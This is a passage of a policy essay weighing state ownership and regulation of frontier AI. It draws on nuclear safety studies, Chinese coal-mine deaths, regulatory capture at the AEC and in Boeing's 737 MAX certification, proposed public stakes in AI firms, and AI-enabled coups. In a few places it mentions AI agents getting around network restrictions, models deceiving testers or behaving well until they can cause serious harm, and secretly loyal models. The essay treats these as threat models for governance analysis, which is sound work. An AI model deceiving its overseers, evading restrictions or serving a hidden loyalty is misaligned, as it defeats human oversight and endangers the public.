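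*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compares the change in safety at reactors that utilities sold with the change at reactors they kept. This difference-in-differences method removes any trend that affected both groups equally. Fires, serious enforcement actions and malfunctions that caused unplanned power changes all became less common at the sold reactors relative to the others, and workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but they show no sign that safety got worse, even though the sold reactors were producing more electricity.

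Hausman thinks this happened because a competitive owner loses so much money when an accident shuts down a reactor. At $50 a megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $1.2 million in sales each day it is idle. A utility whose prices were set to cover its costs had less reason to worry about a shutdown.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, challenged the data and methods in this line of research. After their corrections, the effect on emergency shutdowns was much smaller, and it became statistically insignificant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied in the same journal in *Comment*. The dispute is about whether the sales made reactors safer, and the corrected results did not show that they made reactors less safe.

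Hausman tested mainly the effect of a stronger profit motive, not of state ownership, because nearly all the reactors that changed hands went from one private owner to another. The exceptions were Indian Point 3 and FitzPatrick, which New York State's power authority sold to Entergy in 2000. Governments also owned some of the reactors that nobody sold. *Electricity Market Deregulation* (2019) defines the sales as transfers from regulated, investor-owned utilities to independent producers. Hausman calls the sellers "public utilities", but "public" refers to the service they provide, not to who owns them, as Benson (2019) explains in *Unbundling the Atom*.

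The result still matters for nationalization, because supporters of nationalization argue that companies cut corners for profit, and in this industry a stronger profit motive did no measurable harm. But Hausman cautions that the result depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and that it might not hold for an owner who expects to shut down soon and sees no point in paying for repairs. Hausman also has to assume that reactors with fewer small failures are less likely to have a large one, because no one can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe.

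### Coal mines and well-connected companies

Chinese coal mining seems to offer better evidence for state ownership, but differences in machinery distort the comparison. In the early 2000s, official figures showed several times as many deaths per million tonnes of coal in small township and village mines as in the largest state mines, which also had more machinery.

Suppose a state mine and a village mine each employ 1,000 people, and two workers die at each mine in a year. Machines let the state mine dig 2 million tonnes, while the village mine digs 200,000. The state mine then has one death per million tonnes and the village mine has ten, though the work is equally dangerous at both.

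Township and village mines weren't simply private, since local governments had set up many of them. A state mine could also still have a terrible accident, such as the explosion at Sunjiawan that killed 214 people in February 2005. The figures are probably better evidence that large, well-equipped mines are safer than small, poor ones.

Executives' political connections may affect a company's accident risk more than its ownership does. Fisman and Wang counted worker deaths from 2008 to 2013 at 276 listed Chinese companies in mining, construction, chemicals and other dangerous industries. They classed a company as connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of its city, or had held a provincial or central government post of at least that rank.

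Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year per 1,000 workers, compared with 0.024 at the others. After adjusting for size, industry, province and other factors, Fisman and Wang still found a death rate two to three times as high. The pattern also appeared within individual companies as connected executives joined and left. Connected companies tended to have more state ownership, but adjusting for that didn't change the result.

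The connections seem to have kept inspectors away. Among companies that were connected in some years but not others, the rate of major safety violations reported in the press in years without worker deaths was zero with a connected executive and 4.6% without one. That difference could be chance, since there were few cases, but it disappeared in years when workers died, when the rate was about 16% with or without a connection.

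Some Chinese provinces passed "no safety, no promotion" rules, which barred officials who missed safety targets from promotion. Workplace deaths then fell, mainly at politically connected companies. Fisman and Wang treat this evidence as suggestive because provinces chose whether to adopt the rules. They also found that connected companies paid fewer pollution fines afterwards, perhaps because executives had begun using their influence to avoid environmental rules instead of safety rules. The promotion rules also gave officials a reason to hide deaths.

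These findings suggest that soft nationalization, such as a government taking a stake in an AI company or filling its management with former officials, could make inspectors more hesitant without making anyone more careful.

### Submarines, Chernobyl and anthrax

The US Navy's reactors are the best example of a government running a dangerous technology safely. By the Navy's account, they have operated for a combined total of more than 7,000 years without a reactor accident. Private companies build the reactors, but a single government office controls their design, maintenance and crew training, and its director serves for eight years. The office also largely regulates itself, which is good evidence that an agency can police its own work.

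Other government reactors have much worse safety records. In January 1961 a small US Army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed its three operators. That July, a cooling failure on the Soviet submarine K-19 exposed its crew to radiation, and eight of them died within weeks. In 1985 another Soviet submarine's reactor exploded during refuelling and killed ten people. Governments owned all of these reactors, so ownership can't explain why the US Navy did so much better. Its long-serving leadership and strict training are more likely reasons.

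Secrecy contributed to the Chernobyl accident. On 26 April 1986, operators were running a test with important safety systems switched off. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, a design flaw made the control rods briefly increase the reactor's power. Soviet specialists had seen this effect at another power station in 1983, but the operators didn't know about it. The government announced the accident only after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout.

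Seven years earlier, a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk had released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's leaders didn't admit the truth until 1992. Both disasters happened in a dictatorship with no free press and no independent regulator, so they may be better evidence against dictatorship than against state ownership.

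The record of the American nuclear weapons sites is harder for supporters of state ownership to dismiss. The Hanford site in Washington State made plutonium for the government and left about 56 million gallons of radioactive and chemical waste in 177 underground tanks, dozens of which have probably leaked. Contractors ran the sites, but the government owned them, set the production targets and kept much of the work secret. The Energy Department argued for years that hazardous waste law didn't fully apply there. A court rejected that argument in 1984, but Congress didn't clearly allow states to fine federal sites until 1992. Between those two dates, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Hastings-Woodhouse uses as the model for a board overseeing an AI project.

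Private companies have had disasters just as bad. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. In 2011, three reactors melted down at the privately owned Fukushima plant. A list of famous disasters can't show which kind of owner is safer, because it leaves out the plants that had no disasters.

### What a clean record can prove

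Counting the years when nothing happened helps less than one might expect. Suppose a reactor has the same chance p of an accident every year. The chance of no accidents in n reactor-years is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the statistical rule of three, if a reactor's true annual accident risk were higher than 3 ÷ n, a record of n reactor-years without an accident would happen less than 5% of the time. For the Navy's 7,000 reactor-years, that limit is about 1 in 2,300 a year. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have an accident about every 23 years on average, so the Navy's excellent record can't rule out a risk that most people would find alarming.

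The Navy's record also cannot show that its reactors are safer than private ones. American commercial reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years, with one severe accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979. If both fleets were equally safe, a single accident in their combined 12,000 reactor-years would have a 42% chance (5,000 in 12,000) of happening at a commercial reactor, so the difference between one accident and none could easily be luck.

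An AI project would have a far shorter record, and the approximation is poor for small n, so the table uses the exact formula, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Project-years without a disaster | Highest yearly risk compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A government project that began in 2027 would have to run without an accident until 5027 to show, from its record alone, that its yearly accident risk was below 1 in 1,000. Private companies have the same problem. Five companies with three accident-free years each have only 15 project-years between them, which is very little evidence of safety.

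Even these figures are too optimistic, because the formula assumes that the risk stays the same. A reactor changes little from year to year, but a developer may replace its best model several times a year, and a clean record with weak models is poor evidence about strong ones. The record also can't include a disaster that killed everyone, because no one would be left to check it.

Researchers could instead study smaller failures, as Hausman did, because these are common enough to count. For AI, they might include agents getting around network restrictions, models deceiving their testers, or staff skipping a required check. Researchers would still have to assume that a project with fewer small failures is less likely to have a large one. That assumption is reasonable if a disaster would begin with the same sort of failure, but weaker if a capable model could behave well until it had a chance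 to do serious harm.

### What carries over to AI

The evidence gives little reason to expect that government ownership alone would make a frontier model safer. Oversight by an outside body that can find problems and impose consequences seems to matter more, though a very disciplined organization, such as the US Navy, can sometimes do without it. If state ownership prevents AI accidents, it will probably do so in a way that evidence from these industries can't test, such as by removing the pressure to race.

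Regulation has somewhat better support, but nuclear regulators knew many of the ways a reactor could fail, so a longer review gave them time to ask more useful questions. An AI agency would lack comparable knowledge of how AI systems fail. If it doubled its review time without better tests, it might only delay the release.

Hausman's explanation for the safer reactors applies only partly to AI companies. The Fable 5 order kept Anthropic's best public model off the market for more than two weeks. If a regulator could do the same after a real safety failure, AI companies would have a strong financial reason to avoid one. But a frontier model loses much of its value within months, while a reactor can sell electricity for decades, so a month of extra testing is also expensive for an AI company. A company running out of money might also skip precautions it doesn't expect to benefit from, like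 the owner of a reactor about to close.

The naval program would be a good model for a government AI project in some ways. The project could easily copy the eight-year term for the director and the single office responsible for the whole life of a system, but it would have much more trouble matching the Navy's long experience with one basic type of reactor. The Navy also wanted reactors that would do a known job reliably, whereas a government trying to build AGI before China would want each model to do things that no earlier model could.

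A government project would also need someone outside it who can punish it, and current proposals don't reliably provide that. The FRONTIER Act, for example, makes an exception for lawful federal activities, so the commerce secretary could suspend a private company's model but might have no power under the bill over an equally dangerous one in a federal laboratory. Even with that power, a secretary might hesitate to use it against a project the president favored.

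Secrecy would make this harder to correct. The public learned about the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face because the victim was a separate company that was free to talk about it. If agents in a classified project broke into another classified system, everyone who knew about it would need permission to disclose it.

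## Would the industry capture the state body that controls it?

A regulator with the power to suspend a dangerous model will prevent accidents only if it is willing to use that power. Critics of state custody doubt that the regulator would stay willing for long, because AI companies would have more money at stake in its decisions than anyone else and would know more about the technology.

### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

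The economist George Stigler, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which works mainly for the industry's benefit. A few companies gain a lot from a favorable rule, while the costs fall on millions of people who each lose too little to fight it. Limits on oil imports, for example, cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices, or roughly $25 each. Stigler thought the industry would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. If 100 companies had shared that sum equally, each would have gained $25 million, enough to justify hiring lobbyists.

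Companies usually don't ask for subsidies, because new competitors would enter the industry to claim a share. Stigler expected them to prefer rules that keep competitors out. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. If his theory is right, the leading AI companies should want a licensing law.

Stigler's own evidence was thin. He found that states with shorter railroad hauls had stricter weight limits for trucks, and concluded that railroads were suppressing a competitor. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, report a more innocent explanation, that long hauls are common in thinly populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people. Stigler's theory also fits badly with the late 1970s and early 1980s, when the government removed many of the controls on airlines and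 trucking that had kept new companies out.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think that people diagnose capture far too easily. Every policy benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. They want an accuser to do three things:

1. Define the public interest in a way that evidence could contradict.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest.
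3. Show that the industry intended this, and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

By this standard, neither a regulator's meetings with companies nor a rule that companies like proves capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and scholars long blamed the existing stations. Moss and Carpenter write in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a closer look at the record found no sign of improper pressure, and that listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision. The strict test will miss some real cases, as they admit, because companies rarely write down that they intend to corrupt a regulator.

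The first requirement is hard to apply to AI. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests defining the public interest by the laws Congress has passed. But Congress hasn't passed a law on frontier AI safety, so there is no agreed federal standard for an AI agency to depart from.

Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a rule prevents $100 million of harm and costs $40 million to follow, for a net benefit of $60 million. If industry influence reduces that benefit by $30 million, the public is still $30 million better off than with no rule. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture. If industry influence reduces the benefit by $70 million, the public is $10 million worse off than with no rule, and the capture is strong. Only strong capture justifies abolishing or replacing the regulator, and they suspect strong capture is rare. An AI agency that blocked half of the dangerous models might therefore be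 well worth having, unless its approval made everyone else stop checking.

### How companies win over officials

Lobbying is the most visible way for an industry to influence its regulator, but the prospect of a job can be more effective, because an official who hopes to work for a company may favor it without any promise from either side. In 2011 a member of the Federal Communications Commission left to join Comcast months after voting to approve its merger with NBCUniversal. Carpenter and Moss treat such cases as grounds for suspicion rather than proof of capture.

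Even an honest regulator can depend on companies for expertise. In a complicated industry, officials may have to accept the companies' information because nobody else has any, and their decisions will then tend to favor the industry. The political scientist Nolan McCarty argues that such regulation may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

The last channel is a shared outlook. Officials who spend years among an industry's engineers may come to believe that what helps the industry helps the country. Capture of this kind is very hard to prove under the strict test, since the officials are sincere and the companies may not have planned anything.

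### The regulator that promoted nuclear power

The US Atomic Energy Commission began in 1946 with a government monopoly over reactors and bomb material. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors under licence and told the commission both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it.

Utilities were reluctant to build nuclear reactors because of the expense and because insurers wouldn't cover the worst accidents. The Atomic Energy Commission offered subsidies, and in 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability. At this stage the commission was trying harder to recruit the companies than they were to influence it.

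The two duties had already conflicted in 1956, when a group of companies applied to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, on Lake Erie near Detroit. The commission's own safety advisers reported that nobody knew enough to be sure it could run safely there. The commission granted a construction permit anyway and at first withheld the advisers' report. Labor unions sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961 because the companies would still have to prove the reactor safe before running it. Two dissenting justices warned that once a company had spent millions on construction, the pressure to let the reactor run would be hard to resist. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked coolant in the reactor and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

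The dissenters' warning applies to AI licensing too. If an agency first reviews a model after the developer has spent billions training it, the agency will be under similar pressure to approve the release. This is a good reason to require permission before training.

The commission's credibility suffered most over emergency cooling, the system that floods a reactor's core if it loses its normal coolant. In small-scale tests in Idaho, the emergency water failed to reach the simulated core. The commission issued interim rules in 1971 and held more than a year of hearings, where some of its own experts said the rules were too weak. It adopted somewhat stricter ones in December 1973. The following year, Congress abolished the commission and gave its licensing work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its research and promotion to another agency.

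This history doesn't clearly meet Carpenter and Moss's third requirement for capture, although people often cite it as a classic case. Congress, not the industry, had told the commission to promote nuclear power. That makes the case more worrying for supporters of nationalization, because a government AI project that certified its own models could have the same conflict of interest even if no one lobbied it.

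Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission removed the conflicting duty to promote nuclear power, but the new regulator inherited much of the old staff. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the regulator had still sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

### Boeing checks its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. The agency used to choose these employees, and they reported directly to it. From 2009, Boeing ran its own certification unit and chose the members, who reported to Boeing managers. The unit had about 1,500 people, while the agency's office overseeing Boeing had about 45.

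The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and let it act on a reading from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) officials who decided what pilots needed to learn didn't know about the change, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

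In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, though a jury later acquitted the only pilot charged. Two other facts look more like capture than this deception does. Manufacturers had lobbied for more certification work to be delegated to them, and Congress expanded that delegation weeks before the first crash. After that crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one.

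The problem with the 737 MAX's certification was that the people doing the checks depended on Boeing for their careers. In a 2016 survey of their unit, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. The case doesn't show that licensing fails, because the FAA had the legal power to refuse the MAX. Private ownership doesn't explain much either, since American airlines had an excellent record with privately built aircraft.

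In 2019 the agency's acting head said that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. An AI regulator would find it even harder to do all the work itself, because it would have to hire people the companies pay extremely well. So it would almost certainly delegate too, and the plan in *Certified Safe* already has developers produce most of the evidence.

### Has it happened with AI?

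Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024. None of the experts then worked for a company that developed general-purpose models. In 17 interviews, they most often named these channels of influence:

| Channel | How it works | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which questions officials discuss, for instance by warning that regulation would help China win | 15 |
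| Advocacy | Lobbyists and executives meet officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund researchers and supply their computing | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts about their models or publicize only good news | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to engineers and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence news coverage | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that companies would get weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. These are only a few opinions, from before any American law on frontier models took effect, but they fit Moss and Carpenter's view that "corrosive" capture, in which companies weaken rules, has probably become much more common than the kind Stigler described.

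In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) took a harsher view. They counted 249 instances of capture mechanisms, most commonly shaping the public debate and "elusion of law", which includes breaking privacy, copyright and labor laws. Their count usefully catalogues what companies do, but it uses a much looser test than Carpenter and Moss's, since a company can break a privacy law without having influenced any regulator.

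AI companies have been spending more on politics. OpenAI spent $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and about $3 million in 2025. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start a campaign group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. Divisions like this among large companies make a regulator harder to capture.

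People also move between the industry and government. Rishi Sunak, who set up Britain's AI Safety Institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025. In June 2026 Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, joined a Pentagon policy board, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). Such moves are hard to avoid in a field with so few experts, and they can bring the government knowledge it badly needs.

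Dependence on the companies is probably the more serious problem. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because it changes fast, a few companies have most of the resources, and officials must get their expertise from the companies they supervise. CAISI, the government's testing body, relies on developers to give it unreleased models voluntarily, so publishing a damning report may make the next model harder to get. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic also promised to provide the government with staff and compute for joint research.

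CAISI also has a milder version of the Atomic Energy Commission's dual role of regulating an industry and promoting it. When the Commerce Department renamed the center CAISI in June 2025, it told the center to test models for dangers, serve as the industry's main contact in government, and resist foreign rules that burden American companies.

The June executive order shows how hard the strict test is to pass. Some people in the industry wanted the government to have access for less time than the draft allowed, and the final order cut the access period by 60 days. To call this capture, one would still have to show that the lobbying caused the change and that the lost 60 days would have made the public safer.

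The Fable 5 suspension is evidence against capture by the industry as a whole, since a captured government would be unlikely to take a leading company's best model off the market. But it doesn't rule out that one company could capture the government and use it against another.

### Do licences protect the leaders?

Even a useful safety rule can favor large companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes the economist Sam Peltzman's observations that big drug companies can afford safety trials more easily than small ones, and that many small banks closed under the costs of the 2010 financial reforms. If getting a frontier licence cost $20 million, that would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 40% to a $50 million one.

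A high compute threshold would exempt smaller developers until they grew. One of Wei and colleagues' experts thought the argument about barriers didn't apply to billion-dollar training runs, because the price already keeps nearly everyone out. This is a fair point about today's frontier, but it would weaken if better algorithms made dangerous models cheap to train and the regulator lowered its threshold to match.

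The companies' behavior doesn't fit Stigler's theory very well either. A company that saw a license as valuable protection from competitors would presumably ask for one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, yet it concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. OpenAI endorsed licensing in 2023, but its 2026 blueprint would deny CAISI the power to block a release.

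The same paper presents the people whose work AI threatens as a greater concern. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies would have reasons to lobby a central regulator, and they could use safety as an excuse to keep AI out of their fields. Carpenter and Moss define capture in terms of the regulated industry, but they accept that other interests can capture a regulator too.

### When the government owns shares

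In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI and could pay the returns to American households. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) relayed reports that White House officials had been talking to Altman for more than a year about OpenAI donating shares to such a fund. On 5 June Trump confirmed the government's interest and said the public could become "a partner with the companies". He also said the administration and Senator Sanders weren't that far apart on economics. Five days later, according to Techdirt, Trump promised to host a meeting with 12 or 15 AI executives to discuss giving something back to the public.

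In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders argued that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so humanity should share the wealth. On 18 June he introduced a bill for a one-time 50% tax, which companies would pay in stock. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual AI revenue, according to Quartz (2026). Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business. Seven commissioners would vote the public's shares. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

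Bernie Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimated that a 5% annual payment would give everyone in America more than $1,000:

5% × $7 trillion = $350 billion

$350 billion ÷ 342 million people ≈ $1,020 each

The arithmetic is right, but leading AI companies have been losing money, so the fund might have to sell shares to make the payments. Each sale would reduce the public's votes. Critics told The Center Square that the plan would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad.

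Vice President JD Vance said Trump supported a public stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. But Vance disliked annual cash payments, which he thought would make poor people subservient to rich ones, and preferred to give ordinary people a seat at the bargaining table.

On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5% stake, worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* gave a range of 1% to 5%. Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to give 5% as well, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

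Anthropic doesn't seem to have joined in. A source told Reuters that the company and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). The government had lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models days earlier, so both companies had good reason to want the government's goodwill.

The proposals apparently haven't led to any transfer of AI shares. Congress hadn't passed Sanders's bill by early December 2026, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January.

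#### Profit and voice

A government that owns shares in a developer makes money when the developer releases a successful model and loses money when a regulator delays one. But it already has such an interest through taxes. The federal corporate tax rate is 21%, so from each $100 of taxable profit the government gets $21 and shareholders get $79. Its full interest would be:

- With a 5% stake: $21 + 5% of $79 ≈ $25
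- With a 50% stake: $21 + 50% of $79 ≈ $60

The government already taxes every AI company, so a 5% stake would add little to its interest in the industry's profits. The greater danger is favoritism, because the government would own part of only some companies. If OpenAI alone gave it shares, officials would have a reason to prefer OpenAI to Anthropic. Altman's idea that all the leading companies should give 5% would fix that, but officials would then have a reason to protect those companies from newcomers.

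With a 50% stake, the general interest in the companies' value would be large, and voters would share it. If stricter testing cut that value by 10%, the annual payment would fall by about $100 a person, and a politician who wanted to relax the tests could promise to restore the $100.

The Minerals Management Service is a useful comparison because it both collected billions of dollars from offshore oil leases and regulated the safety of the drilling. The government broke it up after the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010. Many people blamed capture, but Moss and Carpenter cite research showing that voters and elected politicians had also pushed the agency toward the industry and given it conflicting aims. A public that received AI dividends might do the same to the state body that controls AI.

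Sanders responds with a serious argument that ownership gives the public a voice. With half the votes, the public could block a reckless decision from inside the company without waiting for a regulator to find a violation. He told Newsday that the public needs "a significant seat at the table" to prevent terrible things. Directors can also ask about almost anything, whereas a regulator usually sees only what the law entitles it to see.

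A 5% stake would give the public very little say in the company's decisions, and OpenAI's donated shares might carry no votes. It would be better to separate the public's control from its financial return. A golden share could carry a veto over dangerous releases but no right to profits, so its holder would lose no profits by using the veto. Ordinary taxes could fund any public dividend. Fisman and Wang found that politically connected Chinese companies had more worker deaths, which is a reason to keep safety inspectors separate even from the holder of the golden share.

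### What keeps a regulator honest

Moss and Carpenter collect several remedies, but the evidence for most of them comes from case studies. One is to divide power among several agencies, so that a company has to win over all of them. McCarty's work suggests this can backfire in a complicated field, because each agency ends up with fewer experts and depends more on the industry. AI expertise is scarce, so a single well-staffed tester is probably safer than three weak ones.

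There is better evidence for building up the government's own expertise. The legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar compared three public health agencies with the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. The health agencies had developed their own scientific competence and were more independent of the industries they regulated. They also had more political support than an agency that regulates guns, so expertise may not fully explain their independence. The draft Great American AI Act would give CAISI $100 million a year, which would be a start if CAISI bought its own computing instead of borrowing the companies'.

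Publicity also seems to help. Mine safety regulators became more aggressive after well-publicized disasters, and in the early twentieth century members of Congress were more likely to change how they voted on an issue after journalists exposed a scandal. Publicity depends on having information to publish, which is another argument against the secrecy of the White House's testing framework.

Courts can overturn decisions that lack evidence, but only someone with the legal right to sue can bring the case. A developer whose model the agency blocks will sue at once. It is much less clear who could challenge an approval that was too lenient, so judicial review may push an AI agency toward approving models.

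After the MAX crashes, Congress tried to fix delegation with a 2020 law that gave the aviation agency a say in who joins a manufacturer's certification unit and made it illegal for managers to interfere with the unit's work. It is too early to know how well the law works. In January 2024 a panel blew off a new 737-9 in flight, but the cause was missing bolts, not a design that the unit had wrongly approved.

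The strongest evidence for any remedy is still the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors reported more honestly once factories could no longer choose or pay them and someone rechecked their work. An AI agency could use the same approach for the people who run its tests inside a developer. It would hire them, rotate them between companies and repeat a random sample of their tests. The developer would pay a fixed fee but could not dismiss anyone.

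## Would governments misuse the systems they hold?

An agency that no company can influence may still do whatever a president wants. Officials who use public power for their own ends have always needed other people's help, but a frontier model could do the work of people who might refuse.

### Why rulers need other people

Rulers depend on soldiers, police officers and clerks to carry out their orders, and these people sometimes refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but the attempt collapsed within three days, partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. A general later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out. The general didn't do it, and the lawmakers voted that night to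 end martial law.

Refusing an order doesn't always stop it from being carried out. In 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the army replaced him and went in anyway. But a ruler who has to look for willing people loses time and creates witnesses. The philosopher Hannah Arendt wrote in *On Violence* (1970) that only robot soldiers could free a ruler from depending on other people.

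Suppose an illegal order needs 100 people, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is:

0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

If a ruler's plot needs 100 people and each has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them cooperate is about 0.6%, assuming they decide independently. If copies of one AI model do all 100 jobs, they will probably all make the same decision, so the same 5% chance of refusal would give the ruler about a 95% chance of full cooperation. The 0.6% figure exaggerates how much protection people provide, since they tend to follow each other and a plot can survive a few refusals, but a ruler would still find 100 people much harder to rely on than 100 copies.

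Surveillance doesn't even need robots. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees, or one for every 180 people. At that ratio the United States would need 1.9 million. Now suppose an agency already had 10,000 tokens of messages and records a day for each of 342 million Americans, and a small model could read them for 10 cents per million tokens:

342 million × 10,000 ≈ 3.4 × 10^12 tokens a day

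3.4 million × $0.10 ≈ $340,000 a day, or about $125 million a year

The agency would still need people to act on what the model found, but they would not have to read their neighbors' letters first.

### How a small group could take over

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They identify three risk factors: AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with a secret loyalty, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

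| Risk factor | What a head of state could do | What a company leader could do | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to one person | Replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys the top of the hierarchy | Replace employees who might object or talk to the press | Require AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup; divide control of military systems |
| Secret loyalty | Pressure a developer to build it in | Train it into models that the military then buys | Audit models and their training; buy from several developers |
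| Exclusive access | Reserve the best models for a few officials | Keep the best models inside the company and use them for hacking, planning or weapons | Share capabilities with several bodies; monitor internal use |

A head of state can more easily use AI systems that are openly loyal to them than secretly loyal ones, because soldiers and officials are already supposed to follow orders from above. Nobody has to hide that loyalty until the leader gives an illegal order. Secret loyalty suits a company leader better, since it takes technical skill and control over training. It could also outlast the people who created it if a disloyal model helped train its successors.

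State ownership would combine the two positions. A president who controlled both the army and the only frontier developer could do everything in both columns. If the developers were private companies, the president would need an accomplice in one of them to do the same.

No one has yet carried out a coup this way, so the argument is a forecast. Armies in 2026 still need soldiers, and people would notice during the years it would take to replace them. That gives legislators time to set rules, though they may not use it if a rival country is also automating its army. But a ruler wouldn't have to replace everyone. If AI did the work of half the people a coup requires, the ruler would have half as many to persuade, and could choose the more loyal half.

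### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on AI and political control comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied police purchases of facial recognition there. It combined 9,267 reports of protests, demands and political threats between 2014 and 2020 with a database of nearly 3 million government contracts. The database included 28,023 contracts between facial recognition companies and police or other security agencies.

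Local governments bought more of the technology in the quarter after unrest. A rise of one standard deviation in unrest was followed by a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases. The governments also bought more high-resolution cameras.

Governments bought the most AI where they expected trouble, so a simple comparison couldn't show whether the purchases reduced later unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead used local weather, such as thunder, which affected whether people in an area protested when others were protesting elsewhere in China. They checked whether weather that favored protest had a smaller effect where the police already had more AI.

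An extra standard deviation of accumulated police AI reduced the effect of favorable weather on protests by about a quarter. If good weather would otherwise have produced four extra incidents, there would be about three. Where agencies had also bought cameras, the effect of weather fell by about half. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which suggests the result wasn't simply due to better-run local governments.

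The estimate for AI alone is fairly imprecise. It passed the usual 5% test for statistical significance in two of the four versions and only a looser test in the other two. Although no one controlled the weather, areas did choose how much AI to buy, so some unmeasured difference between them could explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues also say that China's political stability doesn't yet depend mainly on AI.

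The study also found that a year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. These findings bear more directly on the need for cooperation, because even this fairly old technology seems to have replaced some of the people who control crowds.

The purchases also helped the industry. Two years after winning a first contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software, including commercial products, and was about three times as likely to have begun exporting. The same economists found in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. These countries' political institutions also tended to worsen around the time of the purchases,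 though this doesn't show that the technology caused the decline.

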